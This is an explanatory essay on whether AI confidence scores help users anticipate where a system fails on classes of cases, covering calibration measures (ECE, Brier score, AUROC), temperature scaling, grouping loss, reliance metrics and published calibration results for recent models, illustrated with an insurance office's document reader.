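# Whether AI confidence signals help users anticipate where a system will fail on similar cases

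## Confidence in one answer and reliability on a class of cases

Many AI systems give each answer with a numerical estimate of how likely it is to be correct. A program that transcribes scanned forms, for example, may return a date of birth with the number 0.93. Designers display these numbers mainly to help users decide whether to accept a particular answer. Someone who works with a system for months also needs to know what kinds of work it does badly. Machine learning, the psychology of advice-taking and the philosophy of probability all bear on whether the numbers also help users learn this.

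Suppose an insurance office uses a document reader to copy claim forms into a database, and the reader copies 95% of typed forms and 60% of handwritten ones correctly. A clerk opens a handwritten form and sees the reader's copy with a confidence score of 0.70. A confidence score is the system's stated or computed probability that its answer to one particular input is correct. The 60% is a class reliability estimate, which is the share of answers the system has got right on a defined group of similar inputs. That group, here the handwritten forms, is called the reference class. The system gives a confidence score with every form, but a class reliability estimate exists only if someone has checked the reader's past copies against the original forms.

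Real class estimates look much like the invented ones. *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) includes an audit in which human reviewers passed or failed text that software had extracted from images. They passed 95% of clean chat screenshots, 85% of email and page captures, 78% of screenshots with mixed interface elements, 60% of photographed labels and receipts, and 45% of handwritten or blurry captures. Because the auditors put handwritten and blurry captures in one group, readers can't tell whether handwriting or blur caused the low pass rate. That rate is also the least certain of the five, because the reviewers agreed least about that group.

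The choice of class matters because every case belongs to many classes. A claim form handwritten in block capitals and scanned at high resolution by the Leeds branch belongs to the classes of handwritten forms, block-capital forms, high-resolution scans and forms from Leeds, and the system reading it may have a different accuracy on each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement of it. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects rival interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines probability as frequency. An estimate of reliability on a class helps the clerk only if she can tell which class the next form falls into.

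A confidence score for one answer is easily confused with an estimate of reliability on a class of cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the statistician Philip Dawid's distinction between reasoning from group frequencies down to the individual and averaging individual probabilities up to the group. An office that averaged up would estimate a document reader's accuracy on handwritten forms from its mean confidence score on them. That estimate can be well off. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), a document reader had an average score of 0.781 per field, yet a manual check of 20 statements found no errors. This suggests the scores were too low, since a reader that got only 78% of fields right would almost never get through 20 statements without an error. But the check was too small to show how accurate the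 reader was, because one that got a statement in ten wrong would still pass about one time in eight. Reasoning from the group down to the individual is no safer. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that a probabilistic fact about a group does not carry over to a person merely because the person is a member of it.

The wording on a screen can further blur the difference between confidence in one answer and reliability on a class of cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) told participants that the model's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" on individuals similar to the one shown. The sentence describes a class, but N came from the model's predicted probability for the single case. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these probabilities matched outcomes well, so the statement was not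 misleading on average. But it did not identify the features that made individuals similar, so a user could not apply it to the next case.

Of all the forms the office might give it, the document reader gets some right and others wrong, and the division between them is its error boundary. The term comes from the experiments in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), which defines the boundary as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and the system's output *h(x)* and returns true if the output is correct and false otherwise. The user's mental model is their belief about where the boundary lies. In its simplest form, it is a function *m* that takes *x′*, the features of the input that the user can see, and returns true or false. "It fails on handwriting" is a crude mental model of the document reader, which gets most handwritten forms right. A finer model would attach a probability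 of error to each kind of form.

### Detecting an error and anticipating one

Detection is recognising that an answer the system has given is wrong. Anticipation is predicting which other inputs the system will fail on, before seeing its answers or confidence scores. A clerk who notices a confidence score of 0.40, checks the form and finds a misread policy number has detected an error. She is anticipating errors if she picks the handwritten forms out of a new batch before it is scanned and types them in herself.

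Detecting individual errors is enough where a person or a rule examines every answer. In many offices, answers whose confidence score reaches a threshold *t* go straight into the database, and the rest go to a reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines two quantities for evaluating such an arrangement. Coverage is the share of inputs whose score reaches the threshold, Cov(*t*) = P(*c*(X) ≥ *t*), and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, Risk(*t*) = E[ℓ(X, Ŷ) | *c*(X) ≥ *t*]. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if higher scores go with lower expected loss. Nobody needs a mental model of the system for this to work, and a clerk can review the low-scoring answers for years without forming an opinion about how well the system reads handwriting.

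Users need to anticipate a system's failures when they must decide what to delegate before it has given any answers. A manager deciding which forms to hand over, or how many typists to keep, has no confidence scores to look at. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, studied this kind of decision in online comment moderation. Before deployment, people searched a set of comments by keyword and chose the keywords for which they judged the model trustworthy. The model would then act only on comments containing those words. In an experiment with 240 crowd workers, these rules gave higher precision (the share of flagged comments that really were toxic) than the model had on its own. People can therefore identify in advance some of the cases a model handles well. However, the study tested predicted labels and explanations as aids, so it doesn't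 show whether confidence scores would help people do this. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give a similar example from medicine, in which doctors know which subpopulations and diseases a system is good at predicting.

An experimenter can separate anticipation from detection with a transfer test, which presents new cases without the confidence signal. For example, the clerk could work with scores for a week, then predict without them which unfamiliar forms the reader will get wrong. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues resembles a transfer test, because some participants had to decide whether to delegate a case to the model without seeing its prediction. However, those in the confidence condition still saw the score, so they could delegate sensibly without knowing anything about where the model fails.

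### How single scores could teach anticipation

A confidence score on one form gives a user no information about other forms unless she can link them. For her to do that, the scores must vary with some feature of the input, and she must see that feature, connect it with the scores, extend the pattern to new cases, and act on it. If any of these conditions fails, she can at best use each score to detect an error on that form.

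If the reader gives 0.95 to typed and handwritten forms alike, the clerk can't learn from those scores whether it fails more often on handwriting. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, found a partial failure of this sort with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, on business invoices. The model got about 26% of the fields wrong. As a measure of confidence, Kumar used a common one, the average log-probability the model had assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. A randomly chosen correct extraction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Kumar's explanation is that these probabilities concern the text the model is producing, while the errors often originate in the page, so the model may assign high probability to noise it transcribes from an unreadable patch. His own comparisons weaken this explanation somewhat.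 A classifier he trained on fuller statistics of the log-probabilities scored 88% on the same measure, against 90% for one that used signals from separate text-recognition software, and that difference means little with 267 test fields. The probabilities therefore held information about errors that is lost to a user who sees only their average.

Scores may also vary with something the clerk cannot see. If the reader makes errors on scans below a certain resolution, and her screen shows the extracted fields but not the page, the low scores will seem random to her. Bansal and colleagues call the general problem representation mismatch. Cases that differ for the model look the same to the person, who cannot understand why it occasionally fails. Showing the page next to the fields would fix this when the cause is handwriting, though perhaps not when it is a subtle fault in the scanner.

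The clerk may notice the handwriting without connecting it with the low scores. In one week she may see thirty low scores, twenty of them on handwritten forms but eighteen on forms from a single branch, so either feature could seem to explain them. She also has little reason to look for a pattern, since she no longer needs a score once she has checked the form. Zhang and colleagues suspected that scores alone might not be enough to build a good mental model, because users would have to extract explicit knowledge from repeated experience, but they did not measure mental models. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes using a second, simpler model to identify where the main one is likely to err and which features contribute to its errors, so that users don't have to find the pattern themselves.

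The clerk must also judge how broad the pattern of failures is. Bansal and colleagues distinguish an over-generalised mental model, which counts too many cases as failures, from an over-fitted one, which misses some real failures. Suppose the form-reading system fails only on joined-up handwriting. A clerk who distrusts all handwriting has over-generalised and will retype block capitals unnecessarily. Her colleague, whose first few bad forms happened to be in blue ink, has over-fitted if he distrusts joined-up writing only in blue and so misses errors in black. People's own sense of which tasks are difficult also affects their judgement. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. One misread typed date may therefore lower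 the clerk's opinion of the system more than several misread scrawls, although it fails mostly on scrawls.

Even a correct mental model does not improve the results if the clerk cannot act on it. Office rules may require her to run every form through the software, or she may be no better than the software at deciphering bad handwriting. Zhang and colleagues found that participants followed the model more readily when its scores were high, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants without scores, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A researcher who measures only final accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a user who never found the pattern from one who found it but had no better option.

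### Overreliance, underreliance and agreement

Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, as when a clerk accepts a policy number that the system misread. Underreliance is rejecting the system's answer when it is right.

A simple rate of agreement with the system does not distinguish appropriate reliance from overreliance and underreliance. Suppose a system reads 100 forms and gets 80 right, and two clerks each accept 80 of its answers. One accepts exactly the 80 correct ones. The other accepts answers without regard to correctness, so on average she overrelies by accepting 16 wrong answers and underrelies by rejecting 16 correct ones. Both clerks agree with the system 80% of the time. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) reports a difference in overreliance that an agreement rate over all trials would have hidden. Labelers agreed with a weak assistant in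 11% of the trials in which it was wrong, and with a strong assistant in 26% of such trials. Those with the weak assistant also did slightly better overall.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that appropriate reliance has two components, which researchers often examine by measuring reliance on good and bad outputs separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measures both for teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to take up correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The two rates have different denominators, so they do not show which error did the teams more harm.

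Even when cases are split by correctness, the clerk's acceptance of the software's reading doesn't show whether she relied on it if she had already read the policy number the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which either the user's first decision or the advice was correct, but not both, and records whether the user switched. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, shows that practice varies when the person and the system both start out wrong and the person stays wrong. An older convention counts this as overreliance, while a newer one excludes it.

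Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by outcomes in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. A clerk who accepts an answer with a 95% chance of being right, and has nothing better to go on, has decided well even if the answer turns out to be wrong. They define the reliance level as γ = Pr[*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>], the probability that the user follows the system's recommendation when it differs from the user's own, and call it overreliance when γ exceeds the level of a perfectly rational user with the same information. They also distinguish between the loss from following the system too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. Their objection is sound for judging whether a person behaved reasonably. Most experimenters still measure reliance by outcomes, and 13 of the 22 studies that Raees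 and Papangelis reviewed report overreliance as a separate measure.

### What mathematics, experiments and studies of professionals can show

Mathematics can show what is possible. Guo and colleagues calculate the expected payoff of a rational user who sees all the available signals, then subtract the payoff of always following the system or always following the human, whichever is higher. If the difference is close to zero, we learn little about people from an experiment that finds no benefit from working together. We also don't need an experiment to know that scores unrelated to handwriting cannot teach a clerk about handwriting, but no proof can show whether she learns from scores that are related to it.

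In a controlled experiment, a researcher shows confidence scores to randomly chosen participants, withholds them from others, and can then withdraw them from everyone. The researcher also knows the right answer to every case and can choose which cases the AI gets wrong. But these experiments are less realistic than everyday use. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used lay people or crowd workers, and that about a third simulated the AI. Steyvers and Kumar add that laboratory tasks often carry low stakes and seldom run beyond a single session, which is a serious limitation if users take weeks to form a mental model.

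Studies of professionals can include participants with the relevant expertise, and sometimes follow them for weeks. A radiologist may understand image features that mean nothing to a crowd worker, and so may find a pattern in the system's failures that the crowd worker could not. However, these studies tend to be smaller, and the correct answer is often a matter of expert judgement. If a hospital introduces a system without a comparison group, its doctors may learn where the system fails from the confidence scores, colleagues' warnings or their own mistakes, and researchers will not be able to tell which of these was responsible.

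## How calibration is measured

The document reader's score of 0.70 could come from several kinds of calculation. These measure different things, so they differ in how closely the score can match the chance that the answer is right.

### Where confidence scores come from

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories, usually by computing a number, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities, π<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>), and the largest probability is the confidence score. If a classifier with only the categories "7", "1" and "4" gives a handwritten digit the logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so it outputs "7" with a confidence of 0.67.

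A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a different random sample of the training data. If 70 out of 100 trees vote for the 7, the confidence score is 0.70. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes a wider family of methods that estimate confidence from the variation among versions of a model. The score measures agreement among the trees, so it may be high for a wrong answer if the samples share a flaw.

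Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Averaging their logarithms, as Kumar did for invoices, keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. Both scores measure how likely the wording is. A model that writes a date as "12 March" half the time and "March 12" the other half gives each wording a probability of 0.5, even if it never gets the date wrong. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) therefore distinguishes the calibration of next-token probabilities from calibration on answers to questions.

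An engineer can measure confidence by running the model ten times on the same form and counting how often it gives the same answer. If seven runs give the same policy number, the score is 0.70, even if their wording differs. This method takes ten runs per form, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of 1.

The easiest method is to ask the model for a number or a phrase such as "very high" along with its answer. This works even when the provider of a commercial model withholds the token probabilities, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *ConfidenceBench* to compare models from different companies. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which models trained on human feedback stated confidence scores that were more reliable than their underlying probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in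 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that this signal is almost at right angles to the one associated with the stated number. Stated scores may therefore leave out much of what a model's internal state reveals about its errors.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

The formal definition of calibration is the same for all these scores. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

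P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence score. Of all the answers that score 0.80, 80% must be right. Nobody can check this exactly, because a finite test contains few answers with precisely the same score. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compare each bin's mean confidence with the share of its answers that are right.

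A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the system is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

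ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|B<sub>m</sub>| / *n*) × |acc(B<sub>m</sub>) − conf(B<sub>m</sub>)|

Here B<sub>m</sub> is the *m*-th bin, |B<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in it, *n* is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose the document reader processes 1,000 forms and its scores take only three values.

| Confidence score | Answers | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
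|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 93% | 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.045, so on average the scores are 4.5 percentage points away from the accuracy of their bin.

The result can depend heavily on the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. In this example, putting all three groups into one bin does not change the result, because the reader is overconfident in all of them. But suppose that 90% of the answers at 0.80 were right instead of 75%. With three bins, the ECE is now 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06. If the answers at 0.60 and 0.80 share a bin, its mean confidence is 0.72 and its accuracy 0.74, and the ECE falls to 0.02. With a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.835, and the ECE is zero.

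Such cancellation occurs in real data. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 63.3% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 0.608. Its accuracy and average confidence differed by only 0.025, but its ECE was 0.106, so it must have been overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

Very narrow bins can make a good system look poorly calibrated on a small test, because each bin holds few answers. If a perfectly calibrated reader gives scores close to 0.80 and each bin holds only five answers, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.13 between score and accuracy. With 100 answers per bin, the average gap is about 0.03.

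Some researchers smooth the data instead of dividing it into bins. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues used both methods, the gap between two leading models was much larger with smoothing. With ten bins, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086. With smoothing, the figures were 0.059 and 0.115, so Gemini's error was almost twice Claude's.

### The Brier score and discrimination

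The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score *p*<sub>i</sub> and the outcome *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)²

A lower Brier score is better. If answers of some kind are right with probability *q* and the system gives them all a score of *p*, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a system minimises its expected penalty by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when *p* equals *q*, and is largest when *q* is one half. For the 1,000 forms in the table, the Brier score is 0.142, of which miscalibration accounts for only 0.003. The rest arises because the system's scores don't completely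 separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. Suppose the office accepts every answer whose score reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, it accepts 59% of the reader's correct answers and 17% of its wrong ones. At 0.80, it accepts 87% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted for every possible threshold.

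The area under this curve, or AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for scores unrelated to correctness and 1 for a perfect ranking. The reader in the table has an AUROC of 0.76. The 70% that Kumar measured for GPT-4o on invoices is the same kind of figure.

Machine learning researchers more often use AUROC to compare categories. For a fraud detector, this version measures how often fraudulent claims receive higher fraud scores than honest ones. Li and Steyvers point out that the version for confidence instead measures how often the detector's correct verdicts receive higher confidence than its wrong ones. They call this property metacognitive sensitivity.

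A system can be perfectly calibrated without any discrimination. The reader in the table got 790 of its 1,000 forms right. If it gave every form a score of 0.79, all its answers would fall into one bin where confidence equalled accuracy, and its ECE would be zero. But the scores would not help the clerk choose which forms to check, and the AUROC would be 0.5. The Brier score would worsen from 0.142 to 0.166, even though the original scores were slightly miscalibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use a constant score like this to explain why they report AUROC as well as ECE, and *CALIBER* (2026) gives a similar reason for reporting both.

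Scores can also discriminate perfectly between correct and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. If the reader gave 0.51 to every correct answer and 0.50 to every wrong one, the clerk could use the scores to find all 210 errors. The ECE would still be 0.49 if the two scores were in separate bins.

AUROC gives half credit for ties, so a system that states full confidence in everything scores 0.5, the same as one that states confidence at random. *The Illusion of Certainty* therefore proposes strict pairwise ranking, which gives ties no credit. On this measure, the reader in the table scores 0.63, and a system that always states the same confidence scores zero.

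### Recalibration by temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. According to the researchers, once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident, which improves its choice of category but makes its probabilities less accurate. Engineers can often correct poor calibration after training.

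The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. With *T* = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in the digit 7 falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The engineer leaves the network unchanged and chooses the *T* that makes the correct categories of a fresh set of labelled cases most probable. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea back to a statistical test of calibration from 1958. They also warn against using too few labelled cases. If the network happens to get them all right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, and the recalibrated network becomes completely certain of every answer.

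Temperature scaling divides all the logits for a form by the same number, *T*. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the reader's answers and accuracy do not change. When there are only two categories, it also preserves the order of scores across forms, which determines discrimination. Confidence in that case is 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the larger logit minus the smaller, so the form with the larger *d* has the higher score at every temperature.

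With three or more categories, changing the temperature can reverse the order of two forms' confidence scores. Suppose that on one form the reader gives its top digit a confidence of 0.64 and spreads the remaining 0.36 evenly over the other nine digits. On another form, it gives its top digit 0.60 and puts almost all the remaining 0.40 on one other digit. At *T* = 2, the first score falls to about 0.31 and the second only to about 0.55. Such reversals happen only when the remaining probability is spread very differently on the two forms, so a moderate change of temperature should normally have little effect on AUROC.

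Temperature scaling is therefore unlikely to help the clerk identify many more of the forms that contain errors. Li and Steyvers observe that improving discrimination typically requires changes to a model's design or training. Even training may improve only calibration. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Before this training, the model almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the outputs it produces, so values that the model rarely stated had little influence on training.

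To solve this, they also trained the model on examples with constructed confidence scores. They ran the model 50 times on each question and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the share of runs that were right and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 runs were right, a correct response would get a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. They also balanced the examples so that low values appeared as often as high ones. When they added this training stage before five kinds of reinforcement learning, both calibration and discrimination improved.

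### How well calibrated current models are

Published results for 2026 models vary with the task and with how researchers asked for confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They asked for a probability from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 meant a random guess among four options. *The Illusion of Certainty* used multiple-choice chemistry questions and asked for a number between 0 and 1 without explaining the scale. Six models took both tests.

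| Model | ConfidenceBench: accuracy | ConfidenceBench: ECE | Chemistry: accuracy | Chemistry: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 83.8% | 0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 72.4% | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 71.9% | 0.278 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 61.9% | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 57.6% | 0.424 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 62.9% | 0.360 |

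Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated on both tests, so stated confidence can be reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well on ConfidenceBench, but on the chemistry questions it stated an average confidence of 0.997 and got 28% of them wrong. The difference could come from the subject or from the instructions, since only the ConfidenceBench prompt specified what a guess should score. A quarter of the ConfidenceBench questions also had unknowable answers, which gave models an obvious reason to state low confidence. A buyer who reads that a model is well calibrated therefore needs to know which questions and prompt were used. The one human volunteer who took ConfidenceBench, with internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053, lower than any of the 15 models.

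Newer models show similar differences on work closer to the insurance clerk's. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models search folders of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90 for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90 for 97 answers. Its confidence on those averaged 94.5, and 95% of them were right. When irrelevant documents were added, Claude Fable 5's accuracy on answers with stated confidence of at least 90 fell to 89%, while its average stated confidence hardly changed.

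Sánchez describes Claude Fable 5 as close to calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, but this applies only to its most confident answers. Of the 20 answers for which it stated a confidence of 80 to 89, 65% were right. The marking program also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form. Across six models searching the fuller folders, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80. After a provisional re-marking, that share fell to about half.

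The clearest failure of high stated confidence comes from *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 161 tasks that require reading laboratory images such as gels, cell counts and plasmid maps. The most accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 26.5% right. For a separate analysis, the researchers asked models to rate their confidence from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 5 ("little meaningful uncertainty"). A rating of 4 meant "likely correct", but no model was right more than 30% of the time on answers it rated 4 or 5. The ratings show this overconfidence even though ECE can't be calculated from a scale without percentages.

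The ratings gave some indication of accuracy. For the seven models with enough low ratings for a comparison, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than lower-rated answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave high ratings to more than 96% of their answers, so their ratings would have been little help to a user choosing which answers to check. Lau and colleagues collected these ratings from models that answered directly from the image. Claude Opus 5's accuracy rose from 24% to about 65% when it could also run code to crop, enlarge and measure the image. Confidence ratings given under those conditions might be better calibrated.

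A model can also state its confidence before it attempts a task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly formulated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only nine of the 87, or 10%. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between the average stated probability and the success rate, because the model was overconfident in every bin.

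The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the higher-rated problems, but the size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of which used related methods. The selection of problems probably also increased the overconfidence, because a model that keeps only problems it rates above 50% will tend to keep those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The study has no lower-rated problems for comparison.

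## Why a calibrated score can mislead about a class of cases

Calibration is an average over all the answers that share a score, so overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose another document reader gives each of 1,000 claim forms a confidence score of 0.80 and copies 800 of them correctly, but does much better on typed forms than on handwritten ones. It is still perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero.

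| Class | Forms | Confidence score | Copied correctly | Class rate | Score minus class rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: typed | 750 | 0.80 | 675 | 90% | −10 points |
| B: handwritten | 250 | 0.80 | 125 | 50% | +30 points |
| All forms | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

The form-reading system is underconfident by 10 points on typed forms and overconfident by 30 points on handwritten ones. These gaps cancel out in the overall average because there are three times as many typed forms. A clerk who relied on the scores would check handwritten forms no more often than typed ones, although handwritten forms make up a quarter of the pile and account for 125 of the 200 errors. If she knew the error rate for each type, she could set the handwritten forms aside in advance.

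The Brier score shows how much the constant score leaves out. With 0.80 on every form, it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. If the reader instead gave typed forms 0.90 and handwritten forms 0.50, it would be 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.13. The difference of 0.03 is the variance of the class rates around the overall accuracy:

0.75 × (0.90 − 0.80)² + 0.25 × (0.50 − 0.80)² = 0.0075 + 0.0225 = 0.03

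Replacing 0.80 with the class rates removes the squared gap between the score and the chance of being right from the expected penalty. Averaged over all the forms, that squared gap is the variance of the class rates.

Using class rates as scores also improves discrimination, raising the area under the ROC curve from 0.50 for the constant score to about 0.73. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct copy scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The correct copy scores higher when it is typed and the wrong one is handwritten, which has a probability of 675/800 × 125/200 = 0.527. Pairs from the same class tie, and half credit for them adds 0.207.

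### Grouping loss

The 0.03 is an example of grouping loss, the part of a system's error that comes from giving the same score to answers with different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition that Kull and Flach published in 2015. Let S be the confidence score, Q the true probability that the answer is right given everything about the input, and C the average of Q over all inputs with the same score. The expected Brier score is then

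E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The three terms are, in order, the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which would remain even if the score equalled Q. For the document reader, they are 0, 0.03 and 0.13 if only handwriting affects its accuracy. If the branch or the scanner also matters, some of the 0.13 is grouping loss too. If the reader always copies a given scan in the same way, Q is 0 or 1 for every form, and the whole 0.16 is grouping loss. Dividing the forms by handwriting therefore gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss.

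Researchers cannot observe Q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate such a lower bound. They sort answers into bins by confidence and, within each bin, use half the data to train a decision tree that splits the inputs into regions where accuracy differs. They then use the other half to calculate the share of correct answers in each region and the variance of those shares.

This raw variance is too high for two reasons. First, the observed rates in small regions differ by chance. Even if every region had a true rate of 80%, the observed rates in regions of 20 answers would have a variance of about 0.008. Second, a bin combines answers with different scores, so their accuracy should differ. The researchers subtract an estimate of each effect.

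They applied the method to 15 image classifiers, using 30,000 pictures that show objects in forms such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. Recalibration of this kind replaces each score with another, so typed and handwritten forms that both scored 0.80 would still share a score. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had confidence that matched its average accuracy, but it was strongly overconfident in one part of the data and underconfident in another. On the standard test photographs, the networks had little or no grouping loss.

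Language models show the same pattern. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed confidence from the consistency of repeated answers. The scores were close to the share of correct answers overall. They were satisfactory for questions about Americans and French people, but very poor for questions about almost all Indian and Chinese people. Yet the estimated grouping loss for birth dates was only 0.002. That figure is a lower bound, and it is an average, so small classes have little effect on it. A class with 1% of the questions and a 40-point error would add only 0.0016 (0.01 × 0.4²).

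Calibration errors can also differ by task difficulty and language. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly to follow English instructions, such as LLaMA3, were well calibrated only in English.

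### What a class rate leaves out

Knowing that the reader gets half of the handwritten forms right does not help the clerk find the ones it misread. If she used the class rate as a score, all 250 forms would score 0.50, and the area under the ROC curve within the class would be 0.50, no better than chance.

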